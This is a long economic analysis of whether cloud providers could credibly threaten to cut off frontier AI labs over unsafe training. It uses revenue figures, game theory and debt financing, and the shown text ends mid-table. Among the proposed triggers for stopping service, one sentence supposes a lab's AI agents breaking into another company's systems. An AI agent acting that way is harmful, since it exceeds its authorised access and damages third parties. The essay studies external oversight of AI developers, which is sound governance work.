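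Until the spring of 2025, Microsoft told investors how much of Azure's growth came from AI services. The last figure was for January to March 2025, when Azure grew 33 per cent and AI accounted for 16 percentage points of that. Microsoft never disclosed how much of the AI contribution came from OpenAI. In October 2026 it began reporting Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars. The first figure was $33.2 billion for the September quarter, up 48 per cent, or $10.8 billion, from a year earlier, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* (2026).

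Accounting rules require Microsoft to disclose what it earns from OpenAI because it owns about a quarter of the company. Microsoft (2026) reported $24.1 billion from OpenAI for the year to June 2026. The September quarter alone brought in $10 billion. In *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, Bishop (2026) notes that this is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and devices.

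Some of that money is a share of OpenAI's sales rather than payment for computing. The share is reportedly 20 per cent, though Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) notes that neither company has confirmed this figure. Microsoft does not report the two kinds of payment separately. Leaked documents put the net revenue share at $866 million for the first nine months of 2025, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), but OpenAI has grown a great deal since.

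If the whole $10 billion were for Azure, OpenAI would account for 30 per cent of Azure's revenue. If OpenAI's sales were running at $40 billion a year, a 20 per cent share would come to $2 billion a quarter, leaving $8 billion for Azure, or 24 per cent of its revenue. On these rough estimates, OpenAI supplies about a quarter of the revenue of Azure, the business that would have to cut it off, compared with a ninth of Microsoft's revenue as a whole.

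Microsoft sells AI models to other customers mainly through Foundry, a service on which businesses build software with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Foundry's revenue more than tripled in the year to September 2026, and more than 120,000 customers used the service, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, but Microsoft gave no dollar figure for that revenue. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* puts OpenAI at about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June. Since OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion, that would imply total AI sales of about $34 billion, including about $10 billion from other customers. These estimates are rough because the $24.1 billion includes the share of its revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

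Anthropic contributes very little to Microsoft's current revenue. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that customers other than frontier labs supplied nearly 90 per cent of the company's cloud revenue for the year to June, according to Tunguz (2026). OpenAI's $24.1 billion was 11.2 per cent of that revenue, which leaves very little for Anthropic or any other lab. Yet Anthropic's minimum commitment is already about 7 per cent of Microsoft's backlog.

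### Whether two labs drive cloud growth

Critics of the AI boom argue that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the growth at the big cloud providers. MZ (2026) checked this claim against public filings in August 2026 and found it exaggerated for Microsoft, plausible for Google and premature for Amazon. MZ spent nine years at Microsoft, mostly selling Azure, and discloses still owning Microsoft shares.

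MZ starts with how customers use large cloud contracts. In MZ's experience a customer commits to a big total to get a discount, plans to use most of it in the later years, and pays as it goes. Amazon's filings fit this. The AWS backlog grew from $195 billion to $496 billion in the year to June 2026, while the average time until Amazon expects to earn it rose from 4.0 to 6.4 years. The average for the added $301 billion must then be:

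(496 × 6.4 − 195 × 4.0) ÷ 301 ≈ 7.95 years

If a customer used a ten-year contract evenly, the revenue would come in an average of five years after the start. For that average to be nearly eight years, use would have to grow by about 61 per cent every year, and the first year would bring in only about half a per cent of the contract's value.

The direction is convincing, but that last figure is a poor guide to what a lab pays now. Nearly 8 per cent of Anthropic's total commitments fall due within a year. That share covers all its suppliers, and payments under Amazon's contract may well start more slowly than the others.

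For Microsoft, the critics' best-known figure is that OpenAI supplied 69 per cent of the growth in Intelligent Cloud, the division that then contained Azure. MZ is right that this figure is mistaken, because it treats everything OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 as new, as if it had paid nothing in 2024. MZ reconstructed the figure by dividing the $17.2 billion OpenAI reportedly paid in 2025 by the division's revenue growth that year, $24.8 billion.

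MZ's own estimate is probably too low. It assumes that OpenAI paid Microsoft between $6 billion and $13 billion in 2024. But OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion that year on sales of $3.7 billion, so its total costs, including staff, were about $9 billion, and it can't have paid Microsoft $13 billion. If it paid $6 billion to $9 billion, OpenAI would account for 33 to 45 per cent of the division's growth in 2025.

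The same problem affects MZ's conclusion that OpenAI supplied 20 to 31 per cent of Microsoft's cloud growth in the year to June 2026. The lower figure is right only if OpenAI paid $15 billion the year before, which looks too high. Microsoft's cloud revenue also includes online Office subscriptions, which have little to do with renting out chips. Azure alone grew by about $29 billion in the year to June 2026. If OpenAI's payments rose from $10 billion to $24.1 billion, the increase equalled almost half of Azure's growth.

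Microsoft reported its September quarter after MZ wrote. OpenAI paid Microsoft an average of $4.3 billion a quarter in 2025 and $10 billion in the latest quarter. The $5.7 billion increase equals 53 per cent of Azure's growth over the year. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because part of the increase was revenue share and OpenAI was probably already paying more than its 2025 average by September 2025.

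Even so, Azure grows by about 28 per cent when OpenAI's payments are excluded from both years. MZ's view that Microsoft "would still be fine" without OpenAI is therefore better supported than MZ's estimate of how much OpenAI contributes. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose all of OpenAI's payments, not just the recent increase, so OpenAI's share of revenue matters more than its share of growth. The share of growth matters mainly for how investors would react.

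MZ thinks the dependence is greatest at Google. The bank UBS estimated that the labs would supply 27 per cent of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026, from which MZ calculates that they supplied 40 to 53 per cent of its growth over the previous year. The UBS estimate can be checked against Anthropic's spending. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion in the September quarter, 27 per cent of which is $8.3 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. If $5 billion of that went to SpaceX, only about $5 billion was left for other suppliers. Even if Google received all of the remainder, Anthropic would have supplied 16 per cent of Google Cloud's revenue.

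OpenAI would have to pay Google several billion dollars a quarter to make up the difference, unless UBS also counted what businesses pay for Anthropic's models through Google. Suppliers may also record the revenue before or after Anthropic records the cost, so the 16 per cent is an approximate ceiling.

If all of the same $5 billion went to Amazon, Anthropic's own spending would be at most 13 per cent of AWS's $37.6 billion revenue in the March quarter. The share would be much smaller if Google received a large part of the money. Anthropic's minimum commitments are about 19 per cent of Amazon's backlog and 24 per cent of the $513.9 billion backlog that Google Cloud reported for June. For now, Amazon and Google would therefore lose a smaller share of their revenue by cutting Anthropic off than their backlogs suggest.

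## What makes a threat to stop service credible

A provider that gets a third of its revenue from one lab would lose a lot by cutting it off, but its threat to do so could still be credible. Threats often work even when carrying them out would hurt both sides. Employers take strike threats seriously, for instance, even though workers lose their wages when they strike. The credibility of the provider's threat depends on what the provider would do if the lab ignored it, and on how sure the lab is of that.

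### Threats that hurt the threatener

Some threats only describe what a person would want to do anyway, such as a shop's warning that it will match a rival's price cut. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) was more interested in threats that a person would rather not carry out, such as a threat to ram another car if it does not give way. If the other driver refuses, the threat has failed, and ramming the car would only make things worse. The other driver can work this out, so the threatener has to show beforehand that he would go through with it.

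A provider's threat to stop service can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the provider more than the lab. Schelling notes that a driver's threat to smash a new car into an old one can succeed if the other driver believes it, even though the new car's driver would lose more. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, also rejects the common idea that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more. Showing that a cut-off would hurt a neocloud more than Anthropic therefore doesn't prove that the neocloud's threat lacks credibility. That depends on whether the neocloud, when it has to choose, would be better off cutting off the lab or continuing to serve it.

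If a provider announces that it will cut off any unsafe lab and every lab then behaves, nobody finds out whether the provider meant it. The threat is credible only if the provider would still want to carry it out after a lab had misbehaved. The economist Reinhard Selten made this a formal test in 1965, and his 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, named it "subgame perfect". The usual way to apply the test is to start with the last decision and work backwards.

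### What each side has to lose

The sociologist Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Dependence rises with how much a party wants what the other controls, and falls with how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. A lab's share of a provider's revenue measures only part of the provider's dependence on the lab, because it leaves out how easily the provider could find another customer.

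Emerson also held that two parties' power over each other does not cancel out. A lab that supplies half of a provider's revenue has a lot of power over the provider, but the provider also has a lot of power over the lab if the lab trains its models on the provider's machines. The weaker party can improve its position by finding alternatives, as CoreWeave did when it signed more customers and Anthropic did when it began leasing capacity more directly. It can also join with others to deny the stronger party its alternatives, which for providers would mean several of them refusing the same lab.

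However, a provider might be able to do a lab enormous damage by stopping service and still never find it worthwhile.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) shows how a supplier's investment can expose it to a customer's demands. In its example, the owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, just enough to break even on the investment, while the next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a rent only slightly above $3,500, and the owner will do better to accept than to switch customers. Economists call this a hold-up, and it puts $2,000 a day of the owner's rent at risk.

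A lab could keep paying $5,500 instead of seeking a lower price, and use the same position to get the owner to put up with conduct that cost the owner up to $2,000 a day.

The press owner can hold up the publisher too. Klein and colleagues call the owner's threat to remove the press credible "even though illegal", because even a short stoppage would be very costly for a newspaper. But the owner would lose $4,000 for each day the press stood idle, even after saving the $1,500 running cost. By Selten's test, the owner would carry out the threat only if it expected the publisher to give in quickly or had something else to gain.

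They add that newspapers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait longer and print almost anywhere, usually don't. A large training run is more like printing a newspaper, because it is hard to move and a delay is expensive. Answering users' questions is somewhat more like printing books.

### A two-step game

A simple game combines these ideas. The lab first decides whether to proceed with something unsafe, such as a training run without adequate safeguards. If it proceeds, the provider decides whether to cut off service.

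The provider cuts off the lab only if:

harm it avoids for itself + gain in reputation > cost of the cut-off

The reputation here is the provider's standing with regulators and its other customers. The lab gives in only if:

probability of a cut-off × lab's loss from it > lab's benefit from proceeding

The lab's loss is how much worse off it would be if it proceeded and were cut off than if it proceeded and kept its service, so the loss includes any benefit the cut-off takes away.

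If both sides know all the amounts at stake, the probability that the provider would carry out its threat is either zero or one, but in practice the lab has to estimate it. Rosenthal, an economist at Bell Laboratories, recommended in 1981 that players in games like this put a probability on each later choice and reason backwards from there.

Two hypothetical providers each rent an identical cluster to a lab for $2 billion a year. One has annual revenue of $40 billion, so the lab supplies 5 per cent of it. The other has annual revenue of $4 billion, so the lab supplies 50 per cent.

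Suppose a cut-off would leave the cluster idle for six months, costing either provider $1 billion in rent. The smaller provider has borrowed against the contract, and trouble with its lenders would cost it another $1 billion. If the lab proceeds, there is a 10 per cent chance of an incident that would cost the provider $4 billion in claims and repairs, or $0.4 billion on average. A provider that kept serving the lab would also lose 5 per cent of its other revenue for a year, as customers left in protest. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

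| | 5% of revenue at stake | 50% of revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from other customers | 38.0 | 2.0 |
| Harm to itself avoided | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reputation protected | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Total gain from a cut-off | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Cost of a cut-off | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Provider's choice if the lab proceeds | Cut off | Keep serving |
| Lab's choice | Stop | Proceed |

Suppose proceeding is worth $1.5 billion to the lab and a cut-off would cost it $3 billion. The lab will stop if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is more than one half. In Schelling's equivalent formula, if defying a threat successfully is worth 1 and being punished is worth −X, the chance of punishment must be more than 1 ÷ (1 + X) for the threat to work. Here a cut-off would leave the lab $1.5 billion worse off than if it had stopped, so X is 1 and the threshold is again one half.

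The larger provider would carry out its threat to cut off the lab, so the lab stops and the provider never has to act. The lab proceeds despite the same threat from the smaller provider, because that provider would keep serving it. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* distinguishes threats that are persuasive in themselves from those "bound to look like bluffs". The larger provider's threat is the first kind, and the smaller provider's is the second.

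Neither condition includes the percentages of revenue. Both providers lose the same rent, and they differ mainly because the larger one has far more other business to protect. It would cut off the lab even if only 2 per cent of its other revenue were at risk, while the smaller one would do so only if more than 80 per cent were at risk.

The smaller provider's threat would become credible if it could quickly lease the cluster to another customer. If a customer with good credit took over within a month, the lenders would have little reason to worry and the cut-off would cost about $0.17 billion in rent. That is less than the $0.5 billion gain, so the provider would carry out the threat even though the lab supplies half its revenue. It could also pay in advance to keep a replacement customer ready. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, uses lawsuits to show why this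 can work. A plaintiff who has already paid a lawyer has less left to lose by going to trial.

The more a lab stood to lose from a cut-off, the smaller the probability needed to deter it. If it stood to lose $30 billion, it would back down at any chance above 5 per cent. But a provider can't create that chance just by being vague, because, as Schelling points out, saying one "may" act admits that one has kept the choice open. An uncertain threat can still be credible if the provider doesn't fully control the decision. A lab might reasonably worry that the provider's insurer or lenders would force it to stop service, even if its managers wanted the revenue.

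The lab also has to believe that it will keep its capacity if it stops. Schelling notes that some threats work only with a matching promise. If the lab in the example thought it had a 50 per cent chance of losing the cluster even after stopping, the certainty of being cut off for proceeding would add only 50 percentage points to its risk, which would no longer be enough to deter it. A provider that competes with the lab, or wants its chips back as SpaceX might, could have trouble making this promise.

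### The provider's stake in the lab's survival

One objection is that a dependent provider has more reason to care about safety, because it would lose its biggest customer if a catastrophe destroyed the lab or led a government to shut it down.

An incident could also lose the provider that customer, but a cut-off certainly would. Suppose the incident in the example would end the lab's contract and cost the smaller provider $2 billion, as a cut-off would. Avoiding a 10 per cent chance of that loss is worth $0.2 billion, which raises the gain from acting to $0.7 billion, but acting still costs $2 billion. Greater dependence on the lab would not help, because it would raise the cost of a cut-off by ten times as much as the gain.

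The objection is stronger for a catastrophe that would damage the whole industry. If governments halted AI training everywhere, the provider might not be able to rent its chips to anyone. Cutting off the lab would then be worthwhile if the provider stood to lose more than an extra $15 billion. This assumes that the cut-off would prevent the catastrophe. If the lab could carry on elsewhere, the provider would give up the revenue and still bear much of the risk.

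The provider also bears only a small part of any harm to the public. Suppose the incident would do $100 billion of damage, so that a 10 per cent chance of it means an expected loss of $10 billion. A cut-off would cost the lab and the smaller provider at most $5 billion between them, so society as a whole would be better off with one. But the provider would bear only $4 billion of the damage, an expected loss of $0.4 billion, and it would leave the lab running. The gap widens with larger catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it is worth, so public harm beyond that point gives the provider no further reason to act.

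### Shorter suspensions

A provider could stop service for a week, or switch off part of a cluster, at much lower cost than ending the whole contract. Schelling recommends dividing threats like this. A country that threatens to end all its foreign aid may seem to be bluffing, because that would hurt both governments, but it can plausibly threaten to cut the aid a little each time the recipient misuses some of it. The first few cuts also make the threat of later ones easier to believe.

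In the example, a week's suspension would cost the provider about $38 million in rent. If that gave the lab time to fix the problem, the provider would get the full $0.5 billion gain for a small fraction of what termination would cost. A threat to suspend service could therefore be credible even though a threat to terminate the contract wouldn't be.

A small threat, however, may not change the lab's mind. If a week without the cluster cost the lab $60 million, the suspension would have to last 25 weeks to cancel out the $1.5 billion benefit of proceeding. After 13 weeks the provider would have lost $0.5 billion in rent, as much as it stood to gain, so the lab could expect the provider to give up around then.

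The result would change if the stoppage hurt the lab much more than the provider. If the lab lost $120 million a week, its losses would exceed its $1.5 billion benefit within the same 13 weeks. A stoppage during a big training run or just before a product launch might well cost that much. Suspensions therefore answer the argument best when timing matters a lot to the lab or when the problem is quick to fix.

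The lab can also act in small steps. It might remove one safeguard, then another, with no single change serious enough for the provider to interrupt service. Schelling saw this problem with threats that leave small violations unpunished.

### Firmness as a reputation

Providers deal with labs repeatedly, so a provider might accept a loss from cutting off one lab to show others that it is serious. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) examines this idea using a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. A price war in the first town would be expensive, but it might deter competitors in the rest.

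The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* works through the problem with 20 towns. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will accept the competitor. Everyone knows this, so the chain has no reason to fight a price war in the nineteenth town either, since doing so can't affect what happens in the twentieth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten called the result a paradox because he didn't expect well-informed people to behave like this.

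Trockel (1986) cites later models by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts in which competitors have some doubt about the chain's motives. If they think the chain might want to fight, a price war in an early town can be worth the cost because it strengthens that belief.

The chain-store result is probably not a serious problem for cloud providers, since they usually hope to renew their contracts and seldom know which deal will be the last. A dependent provider's more practical problem is recovering the loss from a cut-off. In the example, cutting off the lab would cost the smaller provider a net $1.5 billion. If its reputation then saved it $0.5 billion each time it deterred another unsafe lab, it would need to deter three to break even. A provider that gets half its revenue from one lab may not have three others to deter. A large cloud with many AI customers could use the same reputation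 to deter more labs.

Following through on a threat could also put off other customers. Klein and colleagues note that businesses often enforce informal agreements by taking future work away from a partner that has behaved opportunistically. If customers can't tell whether a provider acted for safety or to squeeze a lab, they may decide it is unreliable and rent elsewhere. Stopping service could then hurt the provider's reputation instead of improving it. To avoid this, the provider would need to show other customers clearly what the lab had done.

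### Binding the provider in advance

Finally, a provider could change its own incentives before the lab decides. Schelling describes a commitment as a penalty that someone attaches to his own failure to act. The smaller provider needs a penalty of more than $1.5 billion, the gap between what it would lose and what it would gain by cutting off the lab. It might deposit $1.6 billion with a third party that would keep the money if the provider went on serving an unsafe lab. Serving the lab would then cost the provider $2.1 billion, slightly more than cutting it off. If the lab believed the threat and stopped its unsafe conduct, the provider would get its deposit back and avoid the $0.5 billion in harm.

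A provider could also hand the decision to stop service to someone who doesn't share its losses. Schelling suggests an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat. This might be an outside safety official with the authority to suspend service.

But dependence makes it harder for a provider to make such a commitment. The lab could refuse to sign with a provider that had bound itself, or demand a lower price. The smaller provider would accept at most $0.5 billion in lost business or discounts for this protection, and a lab that pays it $2 billion a year could easily ask for more. This would be less of a problem if every provider had made the same commitment, for example because the law required it.

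The commitment also needs a clear trigger. Schelling advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible and punishing visible acts, such as carrying a weapon, rather than the intent to use it. "Unsafe" is too vague to be a trigger by this standard. A provider might instead commit to stopping service if a lab refuses an agreed outside test, or if its AI agents break into another company's systems.

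A simple trigger will sometimes cut off a lab that has done nothing dangerous. If each mistaken cut-off cost the smaller provider $2 billion, binding itself to the trigger would stop being worthwhile if the chance of a mistake reached 25 per cent. Mistakes would also hurt the lab, which would probably want compensation for the risk.

If the lab goes ahead despite the threat, both companies will want to avoid a cutoff, because the lab wants to keep its computing capacity and the provider wants to keep the revenue. This gives them a strong incentive to agree that the conditions for stopping service haven't been met. The commitment is much stronger if a third party with no share in the revenue makes that decision.

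## What a cut-off would cost the provider and the lab

The two-step game used a single number for the cost of a cut-off. A real provider's cost depends on the loans it took out against the lab's contract, any shares it owns in the lab, and how quickly it could rent the machines to another customer. The lab's loss depends mostly on how quickly it could find other chips. A chip shortage strengthens the provider's position because the provider can more easily find another customer and the lab has more trouble finding another provider.

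### Loans backed by customer contracts

CoreWeave borrows against its customers' contracts a few at a time. In May 2026 it closed a $3.1 billion loan, taken out by a subsidiary that buys the machines for two large customers whose credit ratings are below investment grade (CoreWeave, 2026). Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the subsidiary's available cash comes from the customers' payments for the service and from hedging contracts.

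If one of those customers left, the lenders would lose much of what they were relying on. Lenders commonly guard against this by treating the loss of the contract as a default, or by requiring early repayment unless the borrower signs an acceptable replacement. If the lenders on the May loan demand immediate repayment, the borrower also owes them a premium. In the first year this is a make-whole payment, which generally compensates lenders for lost interest, and it falls to 2 per cent of the loan in the second year and 1 per cent in the third. The agreement also refers to a guarantee by the parent company, so the parent might bear some of the loss.

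Lenders consider the customer's credit as well as the chips. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) describes a loan that received an investment-grade rating and was backed by Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion. Anthropic could not easily take Meta's place in that loan, because its rating is below investment grade. Lenders would probably be much happier if Meta took over capacity that a lab had left.

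Some lenders have started to accept the risk that customer contracts will end before the loan they support is repaid. In August CoreWeave (2026) closed a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average only three. When those contracts end, CoreWeave may rent the capacity to new customers who meet certain criteria. It pays 5.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, compared with 4.5 on the May loan. Even if the whole difference reflects the risk of having to find new customers, it adds only $26 million a year in interest. But a contract expiring on schedule is a smaller risk to lenders than CoreWeave ending one halfway through.

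CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, according to CNA. Its operating income that quarter was $207 million, about 25% of its $846 million interest bill. Operating income understates CoreWeave's ability to pay that interest, because it is calculated after deducting the falling value of chips the company has already bought. Before that deduction and some others, CoreWeave earned $2.26 billion.

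Without the customer that supplied 30 per cent of its revenue, CoreWeave would lose $1.10 billion of this and have $1.16 billion left, assuming it saved nothing on costs. It expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the last quarter of 2026, so it could just about pay the interest but would have almost nothing left to repay the loans.

CoreWeave also relies on customers to pay early. It expected $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months of its November results, more than twice the $4.1 billion of cash it held at the end of September. Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that prepayments and money from hardware partners such as Nvidia should supply most of its capital in 2027. A lab that had prepaid would want its unused money back after a cut-off. Other customers might hesitate to prepay a company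 that had just cut off one of its customers, especially if they didn't understand why.

A prepayment gives the provider some leverage over the lab too. If the provider cuts off service, the lab loses its machines and, until it gets a refund, the money it might have used to rent others.

Oracle borrows mainly in its own name. It had more than $100 billion of debt at the end of 2025, and in February 2026 it said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year from bonds and shares. It also rents much of its space from developers. In December 2025 Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. The leases run for 15 to 19 years and would average about $15 billion a year if spread evenly.

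OpenAI's contract with Oracle lasts about five years, so Oracle will need another customer for some of this space even if nothing goes wrong. After a cut-off it would need one sooner, possibly while many of the buildings were unfinished. Badly timed investments can be costly. SoftBank, the third partner in Stargate, wrote off $3.7 billion in November on non-refundable payments for equipment to power its American data centres, according to CNA's *CoreWeave sparks AI cloud stock rally, lifts Nvidia*.

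### Shares in the labs

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have little trouble paying their debts, but they own shares in the labs they serve. A cut-off could cost them more by reducing the value of those shares than through lost cloud revenue.

Microsoft's stake of about a quarter of OpenAI was worth roughly $135 billion when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. If a cut-off reduced OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, Microsoft would lose about $13.5 billion on paper, more than the $10 billion it received from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter. The same fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $18 billion on its 9 per cent stake, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, which average $11 billion a year.

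Google's holding is harder to value. It owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents reported in the press at the time. It has since bought more shares, but other investors' purchases have diluted its stake. If it still owns 10 per cent, the stake is worth about $200 billion, well above Anthropic's $121.3 billion minimum commitment to Google.

Unlike lost rent, these losses don't require a shareholder to find cash. Microsoft could ignore a fall in OpenAI's value for years if it expected a recovery, but CoreWeave has to pay interest every quarter even if a lab stops paying rent.

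Owning shares in a lab also gives a provider a reason to cut it off if that could prevent an accident. If an accident destroyed a tenth of Anthropic's value, Amazon's stake would lose $18 billion. Suppose a cut-off would prevent a 10 per cent chance of that accident but lower Anthropic's value by 2 per cent. Amazon would then take a certain loss of $3.6 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1.8 billion. The cut-off would make financial sense for Amazon if the chance of the accident were above 20 per cent, or if the chance were still 10 per cent but the accident would wipe out the company.

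### How investors reacted in October

CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 15 per cent on 14 October 2026. The yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16 per cent, a level that usually means investors fear they won't be repaid in full. The price of insuring its debt implied an almost 63 per cent chance of default within five years, about twice the figure a year earlier, according to CNA's *CoreWeave's slump puts spotlight on debt behind AI boom*. Such figures tend to overstate the real risk, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking it on, but the doubling is still striking. Oracle's shares also fell, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*.

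Investors were worried about interest rates and about whether AI revenue would ever cover the industry's borrowing, although no large customer had stopped paying. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, tried to reassure staff with a memo pointing out that the company's backlog was larger than its debts. A cut-off would remove part of that backlog.

By 10 November the company's shares had fallen more than 40 per cent in a month, leaving it worth about $27 billion. The loss of at least $18 billion was more than 16 times what its largest customer paid in the third quarter. A cut-off wouldn't necessarily cause a similar fall, and the shares rose nearly 20 per cent the next morning after good results. But a neocloud's managers would have to consider the effect on the share price as well as the lost revenue.

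A fall in confidence also hurts CoreWeave quickly, because it is always raising money. It spent $14.5 billion on chips, buildings and equipment in the third quarter, four times its revenue. Its finance chief has ruled out issuing more unsecured debt from the parent company through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News (2026). Because CoreWeave needs new loans every few months, it would find it hard to make a decision its lenders disliked.

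### Whether other customers would take the capacity

The opposing case is that none of this matters much while chips are scarce, because another customer will gladly take the lab's place.

CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 per cent in July 2026 and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). The combined rise was 37.5 per cent. Rents for Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30 to 50 per cent from one quarter to the next. Older chips normally lose value as newer ones arrive, so this is good evidence of a shortage. Intrator said in November that CoreWeave could immediately sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was holding some back. Oracle has told investors that it can move capacity between customers within hours.

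The higher prices help a provider only when it signs a new contract. Most of CoreWeave's customers pay prices they agreed to months or years ago. This may be why the short seller Jim Chanos found that the company's revenue per megawatt had fallen over the year to $9.2 million, even as its prices rose. A lab with an old contract may therefore be paying well below the market price, so its provider has less to lose by cutting it off and might even gain.

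Re-letting a whole lab's capacity may not be so easy. By Chanos's figure, CoreWeave's 30 per cent customer uses about 480 megawatts. Anthropic and OpenAI have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to tide them over, so CoreWeave might need around 20 customers of that size to replace it. Only a few companies could take all the capacity, and most of them are other frontier labs or cloud companies that serve those labs.

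Intrator's claim of ten times as much demand as capacity counts only the capacity CoreWeave still has to sell, so it doesn't settle this. If little is left, ten times that could still be a modest amount. Some customers have probably also asked several providers for the same capacity, and would withdraw their other requests once one provider supplied it.

The hours Oracle cites probably cover only wiping the machines and giving another customer access. The provider also has to find that customer and agree a price, and the customer has to satisfy its own lenders. Negotiating a contract worth several billion dollars a year usually takes months. A provider could shorten the gap by talking to other customers in advance, but the lab might hear about it and start looking for another supplier.

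Oracle also can't rent out chips it doesn't own. It told investors in March 2026 that for most of its newer large AI contracts, customers either prepay so that Oracle can buy the chips or supply their own. If a lab owns the chips, Oracle can refuse to run them but must presumably return them and then find new machines for the empty building. Its losses would be smaller, though, because it hasn't borrowed to buy the chips. If the lab prepaid for chips that Oracle owns, Oracle can rent them to someone else but may have to refund the unused money.

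CoreWeave has an unusual protection, because Nvidia has promised that until April 2032 it will buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell. CoreWeave put the arrangement's initial value at $6.3 billion when announcing it in 2025, which would cover about 17 months of its largest customer's rent. It is unclear whether Nvidia would have to pay for capacity that CoreWeave had emptied by choice. Nvidia also sells chips to most of the labs, directly or through other providers, and might not want to help CoreWeave cut one off.

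### A break-even example

Suppose CoreWeave cuts off a customer that accounts for 30 per cent of CoreWeave's quarterly revenue, or about $366 million a month. The machines sit idle for three months, so CoreWeave loses $1.10 billion in rent. It then rents them to a new customer at a price 30 per cent higher, earning an extra $110 million a month. CoreWeave recovers the lost rent ten months after the new customer starts paying, or 13 months after the cut-off.

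The size of the customer makes no difference to this result. If the old and new rents stay fixed, then

months to recover = months empty ÷ proportional rise in rent

which here is 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10. With CoreWeave's recent price rise of 37.5 per cent, recovery would take eight months. A customer that supplied only 3 per cent of revenue would take just as long to replace profitably, though a provider could more easily survive the empty months.

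At a lower rent, the provider would never recover its loss. The table shows CoreWeave's gain or loss over the next three years, in billions of dollars, assuming the old contract had three years left.

| Time empty | New rent 30% higher | Same rent | New rent 30% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | +3.5 | −0.4 | −4.2 |
| 3 months | +2.5 | −1.1 | −4.7 |
| 6 months | +1.1 | −2.2 | −5.5 |
| 12 months | −1.8 | −4.4 | −7.0 |

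The rent a new customer pays matters more than how long the machines sit empty. At a 30 per cent higher rent, CoreWeave could leave them empty for more than eight months and still earn more over three years than if it had kept the lab as a customer. At a 30 per cent lower rent, even a one-month gap would cost it $4.2 billion over the same period, slightly more than all the cash it held at the end of September.

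Slower AI growth, a burst of new data centres or better chips could each lower rents. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein expect CoreWeave to be "among the first and hardest hit" when the shortage eases. CoreWeave's property and equipment, mostly chips, had a book value of $46.7 billion in June. Some investors fear that newer chips will quickly reduce that value (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). The research firm Gartner thinks about 80 per cent of neoclouds could shut down by 2030. If that happened, many would be trying to rent out the same kinds of machines at once.

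Loan terms would slow the provider's recovery even at a higher rent. CoreWeave's loan against its Meta contracts was about 45 per cent of their value. At that ratio, the provider in the example would owe about $6 billion against the three years left on the customer's contract. A 2 per cent premium for early repayment would cost $120 million, which would take about one more month of the extra rent to recover.

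Replacing the loan could cost a lot more. CoreWeave didn't have $6 billion in cash, so it would have to borrow again. If its interest rate rose from 9 to 16 per cent, it would pay an extra $35 million a month, and recovery would take about 18 months instead of ten. This case is pessimistic because 16 per cent was the yield on unsecured bonds, and lenders would charge less for a loan backed by chips. CoreWeave might also persuade its existing lenders to accept the new customer.

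Damages could cancel the whole gain. If the contract didn't allow the cut-off, the lab could claim the extra cost of renting elsewhere. If the lab too had to pay 30 per cent more, that extra cost would be $110 million a month, the same amount CoreWeave was gaining from its new customer. CoreWeave would never recover the rent it lost while the machines stood empty, and it might also owe the lab for lost business. The scarcity argument therefore works well only for a provider with a contractual right to stop service.

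At the higher rent, a provider could make $2.5 billion by dropping a customer with an old, cheap contract. A lab with such a contract would have good reason to wonder whether the provider's sudden concern about safety was genuine.

### What the lab would lose

A lab's loss depends first on how much of its capacity comes from one provider. Tom's Hardware spread the cost of Anthropic's five largest compute deals evenly over their terms, counting SpaceX at its full monthly rate, and got about $103 billion a year. The table uses the same method but with Anthropic's slightly larger November commitment to Google.

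| Supplier | Cost per year, $ billion | Share of the five | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 37.2 | 36% | Nvidia |
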